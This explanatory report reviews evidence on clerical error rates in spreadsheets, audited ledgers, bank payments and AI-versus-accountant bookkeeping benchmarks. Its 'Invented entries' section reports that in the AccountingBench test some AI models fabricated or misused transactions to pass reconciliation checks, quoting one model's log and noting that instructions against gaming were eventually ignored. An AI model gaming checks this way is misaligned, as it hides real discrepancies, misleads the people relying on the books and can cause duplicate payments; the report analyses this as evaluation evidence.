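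The quality of the spreadsheets had little to do with how much depended on them. A staffing rota for a medical practice was nearly perfect, while spreadsheets that calculated tax bills in the billions were hard to follow and full of errors. One small consulting company had no errors in any of its five spreadsheets. Offices differ so much that an average is a poor guide to any one of them, as in clinical data entry.

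Most of this evidence is about twenty years old or older, but researchers still use it. For example, *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) relies on Panko's 2000 review and a later paper by Powell's team to show how common errors are.

### How auditors count errors in a ledger

An auditor is an outside accountant who checks whether a company's published accounts are fair. Auditors can't check every entry in a large company's books, so they take samples. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the methods, distinguishes two kinds of test. A compliance test checks whether staff followed the rules, such as getting a manager's approval for each payment, so it can catch a payment of the right amount made without approval. A substantive test checks whether the amounts are right.

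In a substantive test, the auditor picks items from an account, such as individual unpaid bills, and uses other evidence to work out what each amount should be. The error is the recorded amount minus the correct amount, so a positive error is an overstatement and a negative one is an understatement.

An auditor can give every item or every dollar the same chance of selection. In the second method, called dollar-unit sampling, the auditor counts through the dollars in the account, picks one at regular intervals, and examines the item that dollar belongs to. A bill for $10,000 is then ten times as likely to be picked as a bill for $1,000.

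The two methods produce different error rates from the same books. Suppose a ledger shows nine customers owing £100 each and a tenth owing £9,100, and the tenth balance is £91 too high. One item in ten is wrong, so the error rate by item is 10%. But that item makes up £9,100 of the £10,000 total, so the error rate by money unit is 91%. The £91 error is 0.91% of the total.

Small samples often contain no errors. If 2.4% of items are wrong, a random sample of 100 will include none of the wrong items about 9% of the time, and a sample of 30 will include none about 48% of the time. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) reviews two decades of research on the errors auditors find. It reports that samples this small are common, citing then-recent evidence of samples of 25 to 30 items.

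### The rates auditors found

*Characteristics of errors in accounts receivable and inventory audits* (Johnson, Leitch and Neter, 1981) has the most detailed published figures. It covers 55 audits of accounts receivable (money that customers owe) and 26 audits of inventory (the stock a company holds).

| | Accounts receivable | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an error, median audit | 2.4% | 15.4% |
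| Items with an error, middle half of audits | 0.4% to 8.9% | 7.3% to 39.9% |
| Money in items with an error, median audit | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Usual direction of error | Overstated | Either way, about equally |

The rates by money are higher because large items were more likely to contain an error than small ones. Large items may be more complicated, but the pattern is still slightly worrying, since one might hope that people take more care over large sums. The average size of an error did not seem to depend on the size of the item, so errors tended to be a smaller fraction of large items.

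Many sets of accounts receivable also had a cluster of items that were overstated by exactly 100%. This can happen when a customer has paid in full and nobody has recorded the payment. An unrecorded payment leaves no wrong digit for a colleague to spot, and a count of typing errors would miss it.

These rates are probably too high for an ordinary company. The researchers used data sets from a large accounting firm, which were included because each contained enough errors to show a clear pattern. The contrast between receivables and inventory is more reliable than either rate. An earlier study of 97 audits, also summarized by Caster and colleagues, likewise found that errors were less frequent in receivables than in inventory. Stock has to be counted and valued, and both steps leave more room for mistakes than copying the total of a bill.

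Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985), in *An empirical study of error characteristics in accounting populations*, followed 20 companies over five years and also covered sales, purchases and accounts payable (money owed to suppliers). Errors in purchases and accounts payable tended to be understatements. An unrecorded supplier invoice would have that effect, because the company owes money that the ledger doesn't show. The study defined four error rates and used a broad definition of error, which included some mistakes that left the recorded amount unchanged. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from Johnson and colleagues.

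Most individual errors in company books are small relative to the company's size, but together they can matter. Caster and colleagues summarize a study of 281 errors from 152 audits, in which only about 9% of the errors exceeded 2% of the company's total assets. A review of nine studies, covering more than 1,500 audits, found that corrections reduced earnings and assets by two to eight times the materiality threshold, which is the smallest error that would probably change the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. The uncorrected books had therefore, on average, made the companies look richer than they were.

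Error rates seem to have fallen since then. *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* (Durney, Elder and Glover, 2014) examined 160 audit samples from one large firm. All were drawn after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that tightened the rules for company accounts and auditors. Errors were significantly rarer and smaller than in earlier research, even though the samples were significantly larger.

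It is hard to tell how much the Act contributed to the fall in error rates. Companies also automated much of their bookkeeping between the two periods. Part of the fall may not be real, because the earlier researchers used data sets chosen for their many errors. Still, the 1981 rates are almost certainly too high to describe company books today.

### Errors that remain, and errors that nobody finds

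By the time an auditor sees a company's books, staff have usually compared the ledger with bank statements, supervisors have looked over the totals, and some customers have complained about wrong bills. The rates in the table are therefore closer to residual error rates than to bookkeepers' raw error rates, which could be much higher.

A company's internal controls seem to affect how many errors its books contain. Most of the studies that Caster and colleagues review found more errors where controls were weaker, and one found that companies with their own internal audit department had fewer and smaller errors. A few studies found little or no connection between controls and errors.

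Errors are also concentrated in unusual work. In a study of 2,272 misstatements from 480 audits, 64% came from transactions that the company did not process systematically. Another study found more errors in manual calculations than in automated ones. An accounts clerk may well enter a hundred ordinary invoices correctly and then record a refund from a bankrupt supplier wrongly. An AI agent that takes over only the ordinary invoices should therefore have a lower error rate than the ledger as a whole, even if it is no better than the clerk.

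A deeper problem is that the audit figures count only the errors auditors detected. Caster and colleagues point out that most of the research assumes, without much evidence, that the errors auditors miss are few or similar to those they catch.

Experiments suggest that confirmation letters miss many ledger errors. Auditors often check accounts receivable by writing to customers to ask whether the balance in the ledger is right. Researchers have tested this method by putting deliberate errors into the balances before sending the letters. In one experiment, customers detected and reported only 47% of the errors. If auditors relied on these letters alone, a detected error rate of 2.4% would mean a true rate of about 5%. In practice they also use other tests, such as looking for later payments, and nobody knows how many of the remaining errors those tests catch.

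Customers were also more likely to report a balance that was too high than one that was too low. Five studies found this bias after planting equal numbers of each. The likely reason is that a customer who owes £500 and receives a letter saying £400 has little incentive to argue. If customers report 60% of overstatements and 34% of understatements, an average of 47%, then 64% of the reported errors will be overstatements even when the books contain equal numbers of both. Several audit studies have found that errors in receivables are mostly overstatements, but this could partly reflect how the errors were detected.

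Auditors' decisions can also distort the figures. They plan more tests where they expect more errors. If they wrongly judge a company to be low-risk, they test less, find little, and appear to have been right. Caster and colleagues call this a potential self-fulfilling prophecy. Tight time budgets can lead staff to sign off on tests they rushed or skipped. When auditors find an error in a sample, they sometimes treat it as a one-off instead of assuming that the rest of the account contains similar errors.

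Audited ledgers make people look more accurate than they are. A test of an AI agent usually compares every transaction with a reference answer, so every error the test can recognise is counted. A bookkeeper's error enters the audit statistics only if the company's checks miss it, the auditor's sample includes it and the auditor notices it. If an agent had an error rate of 3% in such a test and a company's receivables had a detected error rate of 2.4%, the agent might still be more accurate than the company's bookkeepers.

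Caster and colleagues propose auditing every transaction in an account after a normal audit, to see what it missed. They also suggest giving auditors simulated accounts with planted errors, so the researchers know the right answers in advance.

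## Bookkeeping: accountants and AI models on the same work

A fair comparison of accountants with AI models would give both the same transactions and score them against the same answers. Digits, a US company that sells accounting software, has tried this for one routine bookkeeping job, sorting a company's transactions into categories.

When a company pays for something by card, its bank sends the accounting software a short description and an amount. Someone then has to decide what the money was for and pick a category from the company's chart of accounts, its list of categories for income and spending. Each company draws up its own list. A payment for paper might belong under "office supplies" at a law firm and under "cost of goods sold" at a printer. A wrong category leaves the bank balance correct, but it distorts the company's reports and can change its tax bill.

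### Twelve people and 2,000 transactions

For *Beyond the AI Hype*, Hapke, Pu and colleagues (2026) hired 12 people, some of them experienced accountants and the others accounting students about to graduate, and divided them into four groups of three. Each group received 500 transactions from a single business. Each member sorted all 500 into categories independently, using the bank's description, the amount, the account on the other side of the transaction and the business's list of categories. The AI models received the same information in a written prompt. One example is an Uber trip for $44.80 on a company credit card, with "Travel" and "Meals" among the possible categories.

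The people matched the reference answer 79.1% of the time, an error rate of 20.9%. They took about 34 seconds per transaction, or 4 hours and 43 minutes for the full 500. The best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, effectively tied with them at 78.8%, a difference of six transactions in 2,000.

The 20.9% error rate is not directly comparable with the 2.4% of items that auditors found wrong in a typical set of receivables, because the two figures count different things. Auditors of receivables check whether customers owe what the ledger shows, so they would not come across a taxi ride filed under meals. Audit figures also leave out errors that staff have already corrected, while the 20.9% is a raw error rate.

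On 10.4% of the transactions, all three members of a group chose different categories, so at least two of them were wrong. Some transactions were probably hard for everyone, because independent errors are unlikely to produce this much disagreement. If each person had a 20.9% chance of error on every transaction, independently of the others, two or more would be wrong on about 11% of transactions. (This assumes that 79.1% is the average of the individual scores, which the paper doesn't state.) All three would then disagree on 10.4% only if people who were wrong together almost never picked the same wrong category, which seems unlikely because one wrong category is often more tempting than the others.

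A bank description often doesn't show what a payment was for. An $86 payment to Amazon could be for printer ink, a keyboard or a client's birthday present, and even a skilled accountant can't tell which from the description alone.

### What the accountants couldn't see

A company's regular bookkeeper who is unsure about a transaction can look up how the business recorded its last payment to Amazon, open the receipt or email the owner. The 12 people in the study couldn't, because Hapke and colleagues wanted them to have exactly the same information as the models. This makes the comparison even-handed, but it also means that 79.1% is the accuracy of people unfamiliar with the business making a first guess. A regular bookkeeper would presumably do much better, though Digits hasn't published a figure for one.

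The results give some indirect evidence of how much the missing history matters. Digits' own product, which learns from a business's past bookkeeping, scored 93.5% on the full set of 17,792 transactions from more than 100 businesses, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.1%. Longer reasoning raised Gemini's score only from 71.6% to 72.1%. It helped OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more, raising its score from 64.2% with no reasoning to 70.3% at its highest setting, still below Gemini's. If the models had mainly lacked accounting skill, longer reasoning would probably have helped the best of them more.

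The choice of businesses also had a large effect on scores. The 2,000 transactions given to people came from only four businesses, and Gemini scored nearly seven points higher on them than on the full set. That difference is more than twenty times the gap between Gemini and the people. If people and models find the same businesses difficult, the 12 people might have scored only about 72% on the full set.

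It is also unclear how reliable the reference answers are. Hapke and colleagues report that US accountants reviewed every transaction and its expected category, but not how many reviewers there were or how often they disagreed. Three trained people each chose a different category for a tenth of the transactions, so reviewers working independently would almost certainly have disagreed on some. Some of the 20.9% may therefore be reasonable choices that differed from the reviewers'. People also tend to be more lenient when they review an existing answer. A reviewer who sees "Travel" next to an Uber trip will probably accept it, even if they would have chosen "Client entertainment" themselves.

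All the transactions came from businesses that use Digits. If the company's software suggested some of the original categories, the reference answers may be biased towards its own product. The paper doesn't say whether this happened.

Digits has an interest in the result. Insightful Accountant's *Digits launches AI Agents for its Autonomous General Ledger*, adapted from the company's publicity, uses the human score to claim that Digits' bookkeeping agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as outsourced accountants. This comparison is much less fair than the one between the accountants and the general-purpose models, because the agent could draw on past bookkeeping and the accountants couldn't.

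Descriptions of the 12 people also differ. According to Accounting Today's *Digits says its AI agents can automate 95% of bookkeeping*, a company presentation described them as professionals from 12 outsourcing firms, with between a few years and more than 30 years of experience as certified public accountants (CPAs), who are licensed by US states. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which includes several students in the group. The difference affects how to interpret the 79.1%, because a group with several students may well score lower than a group of experienced CPAs.

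### Newer models, same people

In June 2026 Digits announced that general-purpose models had passed the human baseline for the first time. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that the new edition tested 13 models on the same 2,000 transactions. Five beat the accountants. According to Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, the best scored 81%, or 87% with tools and more information about the business.

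| Who sorted the transactions | The 2,000 given to people | All 17,792 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 accountants and students | 79.1% | Not tested |
| Best general-purpose model, January 2026 | 78.8% | 72.1% |
| Best general-purpose model, June 2026 | 81% | No figure given |
| The same, with added context and tools | 87% | No figure given |
| Digits' own product | 97.8% | 93.5% |

The human score in this contest was almost certainly reused. PYMNTS's *Digits Adds AI Agents to Accounting Platform* had already reported it in June 2025, with the same 12 accountants and the same 79.1%. The January 2026 paper repeats both figures, and the June announcement doesn't mention a new group of people. Reusing the score is defensible, since the transactions were the same and accountants probably didn't change much in a year. But the winning margin was about 38 transactions in 2,000, and a different 12 accountants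 could easily have scored two percentage points higher or lower.

The models' lead has since shrunk. In the middle of 2026, the ranking on Digits' website placed six models above the accountants, several of them at more than one reasoning setting. By late November, Digits' equivalent list placed only two above them, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Digits says its own product is 23% more accurate than the best general-purpose model. If the product still scores 97.8%, that model scores about 79.5%, less than half a percentage point above the accountants.

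Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both rank below the accountants. GPT-6 Luna ranks above them at three reasoning settings and below them at its highest, which suggests that many of the differences are noise. In the first edition, Hapke, Howard and colleagues (2025) found that the best model was about 66% accurate, so models did improve for a while. Digits now says that the accuracy of unaided models has levelled off and even fallen since June, and that it improves when the models can see the ledger's history. The simplest explanation is that both people and models are close to the limit of what anyone can work out from a bank description.

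The result with tools is probably more useful to an employer. It is also closer to what an AI agent does, because the other scores come from models that answered a single prompt. The enhanced set-ups scored six points higher, but Digits found that they were 5 to 22 times slower and used 8 to 19 times as many resources. Digits has an interest in stressing these drawbacks, since its own product avoids them.

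### Closing the books

Sorting transactions is one step in the month-end close, in which a company finishes its accounts for the month. Digits' *What Is Continuous Close?* describes how unsorted transactions and unchecked accounts traditionally pile up until the end of the month. The bookkeeper then sorts the remaining transactions and reconciles each account, which means comparing the ledger with an outside record, such as a bank statement, and explaining every difference. If the ledger shows £40,000 and the bank shows £41,250, the difference may be a £1,250 payment to the paper supplier that hasn't yet left the bank.

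The bookkeeper also has to put costs and income in the right month. If the paper arrived on 28 March and the invoice on 4 April, the bookkeeper records the cost in March with an entry called an accrual. When every account makes sense, the company produces its reports and starts the next month from the closing balances.

AI models have done much worse at closing the books than at sorting transactions. When DualEntry, another accounting software company, first tested 19 models on 101 accounting tasks, the best scored 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), the top model scored 92% on sorting transactions and writing ledger entries but only 50% on the close. In a later update, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), the best model still failed about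 one task in six overall.

An article in Accounting Today criticizes DualEntry's test and others like it because the model has to do in one pass, with no surrounding software, work that a person or an agent would do in more than one. The criticism seems right, and it applies equally to the 12 accountants in the Digits study, whose score came from working in a way that accountants normally don't.

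In 2025, a New York research team, Penrose, published AccountingBench, which tests models by having them close a real company's books month after month. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the test covers a year of data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with a CPA's.

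Members of the Penrose team explained the set-up on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. Each model started with the company's chart of accounts and eight months of past entries, so it had much of the history that the people in the Digits study lacked. It could also search the records and write programs. The team cleared the model's working memory at the start of each month, but the model could still look up its earlier decisions and notes.

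The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's after the first month, but later drifted more than 15% from them, or about half a million dollars. The team charted only the best of three runs for each model, so a typical run was probably worse.

These percentages are shares of money, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a balance, so a ledger within 1% of the right total could still have far more than 1% of its transactions in the wrong place. Even in the good months, the models put some costs in the wrong category. Claude, for example, filed a web-hosting bill as a software subscription, even though past entries showed how the company categorized such bills.

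The drift came partly from mistakes that carried over from month to month. A team member described a bank account whose opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. In such cases, models tended to do nothing, or to make one pass through the transactions without removing duplicates, which left the next month's starting point even worse. Claude also tended to stop using a tool for the rest of a session after the tool had failed two or three times, in some cases even though Claude had already fixed the fault.

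A human bookkeeper would rarely work in such isolation for a year. An owner, a manager or an outside accountant would probably notice a six-figure discrepancy and ask about it. The later months of AccountingBench therefore show what happens when nobody corrects an agent's books. The fair human comparison would be a bookkeeper whose books also go uncorrected, but Penrose didn't test one. Its CPA supplied the reference answers, so the CPA's own error rate is unknown.

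### Invented entries

Some models made their accounts match the bank's records by falsifying entries. The Hacker News discussion quotes Penrose's report, which describes models "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones" to pass the reconciliation checks. In one log, a model that was having trouble with plus and minus signs wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

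An AI agent can pass a reconciliation check by inventing a transaction, because the check compares only totals. Suppose nobody has recorded a £1,250 payment to a paper supplier, so the ledger shows £40,000 in the bank while the bank statement shows £38,750. If an agent can't find the cause and adds a £1,250 software subscription that the company never bought, the totals will agree and the check will pass. But the ledger will contain a false purchase and still list the paper invoice as unpaid, so a clerk may pay it again.

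Comparing every account with a CPA's version would expose the false entry, because the software account would be £1,250 too high. Few companies have a second, correct set of books, so in practice someone would have to ask for the receipt.

A team member reported that explicitly telling the models not to game the checks made them do it less at first, but that they eventually ignored the instructions. Penrose singled out Claude and Grok for trying one thing after another until something got past the checks. The models dated from mid-2025, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Penrose hasn't published a rate, so it isn't clear how common invented entries were even then.

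Penrose's report adds that a human accountant would never behave like this. Some forum users disagreed. One wrote that bookkeepers very often create entries just to make the books agree, and another said these are usually called plug entries. An accountant who can't explain a small difference may post it to an account set aside for unexplained items, where the next person can see that something needs investigating, whereas a made-up subscription hides the problem. Some human bookkeepers surely hide differences this way too, but neither Penrose nor the forum users had figures on how many.

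### Tasks with a strict pass mark

Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* (2026) describes a more recent test of AI agents on a wider range of accounting work. Its 160 tasks are set in 10 fictional companies, each frozen at the month-end close with its own ledger, spreadsheets and documents. Mercor recruits professionals to help train and test AI models, and Ramp sells company cards and accounting software. More than 40 accounting professionals, with a median of 11 years' experience, wrote the tasks, solved them and listed what a correct answer must contain, with an average of 13.7 criteria per task.

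Mercor ran each model eight times on every task. Claude Fable 5 met the most criteria, 56.4% on a typical attempt, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. A much smaller share of attempts met every criterion for a task.

| Result over eight attempts | Share of tasks | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved at least once (pass@8) | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Fully solved every time (pass^8) | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
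| Never fully solved by any model | 58% | None |

The most consistent model could reliably do about four of the 160 tasks. Mercor hasn't published scores for newer models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have successors, so the best agents can probably do better now.

The models failed for a different reason than in the Digits study. The information they needed was in the files, and they usually found it. Mercor and its experts attribute about seven in ten failures of the top three models to faulty reasoning. For example, a model might spot a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final ledger entry.

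The spending limit also made a large difference to scores. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 56.4% with a limit of $50, when it spent about $32 per attempt. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four points of that higher score for about $5. According to Digits' publicity, its outsourced accountants cost roughly $40 an hour, so one attempt by the top model costs about as much as 48 minutes of an accountant's time.

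APEX-Accounting has no human baseline. Mercor writes that the best models complete just over half of the work a professional would, but this assumes a professional would meet every criterion. The experts who solved the tasks also wrote the criteria, so their answers are right by definition. Nobody tested a second group of accountants on the tasks.

A second group would almost certainly score below 100%, perhaps far below. Suppose an accountant has a 98% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. With 13.7 criteria per task, that accountant would fully solve about 76% of tasks. If eight equally good accountants each tried the same task, all eight would solve it only about 11% of the time. That is far above 2.6%, but also far below the perfect score that Mercor's wording implies. The real figure would probably be higher, because the accountants' errors would be correlated.

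Grading errors may also lower the strictest scores. An AI model judges the answers, and it agrees with human experts 97% of the time. If this means 97% of individual criteria, and if the other 3% are random grading errors, a flawless answer would be marked wrong on at least one criterion in about a third of attempts. The true effect must be smaller, since clear, correct answers are easier to grade than muddled ones. But when a model has to pass every criterion eight times in a row, one wrongly failed criterion in any attempt is enough to fail it.

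### Accountants who work with AI

Most accountants who use AI let the software suggest a category for each transaction, then accept or change it. Their clients are therefore affected by the error rate of the accountant and the software together.

For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) worked with a company that sells AI-based accounting software, surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. Public Accountant reports that they also finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner, moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to other work, and kept ledgers with 12% more detail.

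Choi and Xie treat the faster close and the more detailed ledgers as signs of better quality, but neither is an error rate. A close can be faster because the books are in better order or because people check less, and a longer list of categories gives more chances to pick the wrong one. The gains in speed seem more convincing than the gains in quality.

It is also hard to tell how much of any gain the AI caused, because the firms chose to adopt it, and a well-run firm may be both more likely to buy new software and quicker to close its books. Nearly all the accountants in the survey used the partner company's software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so they may think better of AI than accountants in general do. Even so, 62% of accountants told the researchers they worried about errors, as CFO Dive reports.

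Choi and Xie have registered an experiment that would deal with the first problem. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants, give some of them AI assistance, and have everyone sort transactions and reconcile accounts. Because the researchers decide who gets the AI, a difference in errors between the groups would be good evidence of its effect. The experiment would also provide error rates for accountants with and without AI, a comparison the Digits study lacks.

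The software shows a confidence level for each suggestion. Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works, reports that senior accountants in the study stepped in when confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions even when the software had marked them as uncertain.

The effect on errors could be large. Suppose the software sorts 1,000 transactions, gets 190 wrong, and marks 200 as uncertain, including 120 of the wrong ones. A senior accountant who checks all the marked transactions and corrects every error among them leaves the 70 errors that the software didn't mark, while a junior who accepts every suggestion leaves all 190.

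## Bank payments: rare errors with large losses

A bookkeeper who files a taxi ride under meals can easily correct it later. Someone who sends money to the wrong account, or sends too much, has to get it back from the recipient. Banks and accounts departments therefore check payments more than most clerical work, and large errors seldom get through. Their rarity makes error rates for payments hard to measure, and the rates are even harder to interpret because one large error can cost more than years of small ones.

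### How a payment is approved, sent and recalled

To pay the paper supplier's £1,250 invoice, a clerk enters the supplier's account details and the amount. A second person checks the entry against the invoice and approves it. Banks call these two people the maker and the checker, and the arrangement "four eyes". Large sums may also need a third person's approval. The software then releases the payment, and the bank sends the money.

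If a payment is sent to an account number that doesn't exist, the receiving bank normally returns it. If the number belongs to a real account, the payer has to ask for the money back. In the UK, the payer's bank sends a claim to the recipient's bank. Griffin, a UK bank, gives the recipient 15 working days to dispute the claim and gives the payer's bank a final answer after 20 days, which may be that the recipient keeps the money. A supplier that received £12,500 instead of £1,250 would probably return the difference to keep the payer's business, but a stranger has less reason to cooperate.

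### The Revlon transfer

A well-documented payment error happened at Citibank on 11 August 2020. Citibank was the agent for a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. That day it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them about $900 million, because it also repaid all the principal Revlon still owed, using its own money.

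Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit without a jury, explained how this happened in his February 2021 decision. Some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a new one, and Citibank had to take them out of the old loan while leaving the others in. The easiest way to do this in its software, Flexcube, was to enter a repayment of the whole loan. That would trigger the interest payments, and the operator would divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank.

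Flexcube would send the principal to the lenders unless someone overrode the default. According to Citibank's manual, the operator had to enter the wash account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal". The operator, who worked for a contractor in India, filled in only "principal". A colleague at the same contractor checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval, writing in an email that the principal was going to the wash account. All three believed that filling in "principal" was enough.

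Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without giving the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning matched what the staff expected.

In Reason's terms this was a mistake, because the plan itself was wrong. It would have been a slip if the operator had known about all three fields and overlooked two. It wasn't a violation, since nobody meant to break the rule in the manual.

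The three approvals did little because the error came from a false belief that both reviewers shared with the operator. The entry looked right to them however carefully they read it.

Citibank's staff discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders agreed to return a total of about $385 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The other lenders had received more than $500 million, and their investment managers refused to return it. The managers argued that the payments exactly matched what Revlon owed and, as Lincoln Daily News reported, that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake.

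Furman ruled for them under New York's discharge-for-value doctrine, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. He found it close to irrational to suppose that Citibank had made an unprecedented error of nearly a billion dollars. He was arguing partly from error rates, since he treated such errors as too rare for a lender to consider.

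In September 2022, the Second Circuit unanimously vacated his judgment in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP*. It held that the doctrine didn't apply because the loan was not due for another three years. It also held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have made inquiries. The ruling made it possible for Citibank to recover the rest of the money two years after the data-entry error, which had been found within a day.

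### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a nominally much larger error in April 2024 but lost nothing. It credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*). For comparison, all payments through ACH, the main US network for payroll and bills, totaled $86.6 trillion in 2021 (Federal Reserve, 2025, *National Payment Volumes, Detailed Data, DFIPS (CY 2021)*).

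The trouble began when a screening system blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's account in Brazil as possible sanctions breaches. Staff soon cleared them, but the payments remained stuck, so Citi's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

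A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, missed the error too. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the credit posted. Citi reversed the entry several hours later. No money left the bank, and Citi told Gandel and Franklin that its controls would have stopped any from leaving.

Leaving the zeros in place was probably a slip, though it would be a mistake if nobody had told the employee to delete them. Either way, two people passed an amount far larger than the assets of any bank. The third employee looked at the balances, which would have been wrong whatever the cause, so this check didn't require understanding the back-up screen. A third person reading the same screen might well have approved the entry, as the third person did at Citibank in 2020.

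The Washington Times (2025) describes another error at Citi in the same month. An employee pasted an account number into the amount field, and the bank credited about $6 billion to a wealth-management account, more than a thousand times the intended sum. The bank found the error the next business day.

An internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin lists 10 near misses of at least $1 billion at Citi in 2024 and 13 in 2023. A near miss here is a payment of the wrong amount that the bank recovers. Former regulators and risk managers told them that near misses of this size were unusual among US banks. However, banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures for comparison. We also can't calculate an error rate, because the report as described doesn't give the number of payments that Citi's staff entered by hand.

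### Returned payments in the United States

Payment networks also record errors far more ordinary than these. In the ACH network, a receiving bank that can't carry out a payment returns it with a code giving the reason. The industry classes returns for closed accounts, missing accounts and invalid account numbers as administrative returns.

The most useful published rate is old. For *A Method for Improving the Benchmarks Used to Monitor ACH Returns* (2010), Armantier, Braun and colleagues studied 1.2 billion consumer debits from 2006. In a consumer debit, a company such as an electricity supplier collects money from a customer's account. Banks returned 1.8% of the debits, mostly for lack of funds. Administrative problems accounted for only about 10% to 15% of returns, or roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of all the debits.

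This rate is close to the pooled rate of 0.29% of fields for single entry in clinical research, but the resemblance means little. A customer who closes an account and forgets to tell the electricity company causes an administrative return even though nobody mistyped anything. A wrong account number may also not cause an administrative return if it belongs to somebody else. The rate includes errors by customers, company clerks and banks, which the codes don't separate. Debits are also a doubtful guide to supplier payments, because the payer's own staff enter the recipient's details for supplier payments.

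Return rates varied widely between the banks that submitted the debits. Half of these banks had 0.7% or less of their debits returned for any reason, compared with an average of 1.8%. Among banks with at least 100 debits, the 5% with the highest rates accounted for more than a quarter of all returns. The customers and businesses that a bank serves probably explain much of this variation, so a high return rate doesn't necessarily mean that its staff are careless.

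The study also produced incidental evidence of a second kind of clerical error. The researchers tried to match each return with the original payment, but even after allowing for timing, they could not find a unique match for about a tenth of returns. Staff at the Federal Reserve, which runs part of the network, told them that manual entry errors and badly designed software often garbled details on the return. Some failures must have had other causes, so a tenth overstates the error rate for this work. Still, the paperwork for correcting a failed payment seems to have been much less accurate than the payments themselves.

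Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, reports in its *Request for Comment/Request for Information* (2026) that eight return codes account for about 35% of returns. That figure covers the whole network, and the eight codes include duplicate payments, frozen accounts and payments that customers deliberately stopped, so it doesn't mean that administrative errors have become two or three times as common since 2006. Calculating an error rate from it would also require the total number of returns and payments.

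Nacha (2025) also says it may open an inquiry if administrative returns exceed 3% of a company's debits. That limit is at least ten times the average in the 2006 data, so it doesn't indicate a typical rate.

A bank can reject a return that arrives late, goes to the wrong place or contains wrong data. Banks rejected about 337,000 returns in 2025, worth $634.5 million. This is one of the few public counts of errors that are mostly the banks' own, though software causes some of them. The receiving banks corrected or contested about 89,000 of the rejections (26%), worth $336.8 million (53% of the total value). The share is higher by value presumably because banks put more effort into disputing large rejections.

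### Misdirected payments in the United Kingdom

British banks have tried to prevent misdirected payments by checking names. Someone setting up a payment enters a name along with the account number and sort code, which identifies the bank and branch. A service called Confirmation of Payee compares that name with the one on the account (Payment Systems Regulator, *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17*, 2025). Before the service began in 2020, a payer who mistyped the number often had no way to tell whose account it was.

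Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on* reports that claims for money sent to an incorrect account have fallen by 59% as a share of Faster Payments, the UK system for near-instant transfers. The article was written by a member of the team that built Confirmation of Payee. It doesn't give the rate before or after the fall, so readers can't work out how common these claims are.

Name checks probably caused much of the fall. They directly address this kind of error, and they now cover about 99% of Faster Payments, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). But the 59% figure has no comparison group. If people made more repeat payments to accounts they had already saved, claims per payment would have fallen even without the checks. The claims also leave out errors that payers never noticed or didn't report.

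These claims mainly concern errors by the banks' customers, including private individuals and clerks in company accounts departments. Griffin handles its own errors separately, as "bank error claims". If other banks do the same, the UK banking industry already has the data to calculate an operator error rate, but no public total seems to exist.

A name check would not have stopped the Revlon transfer, because the money went to the lenders named on the accounts. It also cannot detect an extra zero on the paper supplier's invoice.

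### Clerks, suppliers and bank operators

There is little evidence on error rates among clerks who prepare payments in companies. In the *Faster payments survey report 2022* (2022), three in four respondents put their payroll payment error rate below 1%. Employers or payroll teams reported these figures themselves, and people who build spreadsheets badly underestimate their own errors. Payroll staff may estimate theirs more accurately, because underpaid employees usually complain, though overpaid ones may not. The survey also doesn't show whether a typical office's error rate is nearer 0.9% or 0.01%.

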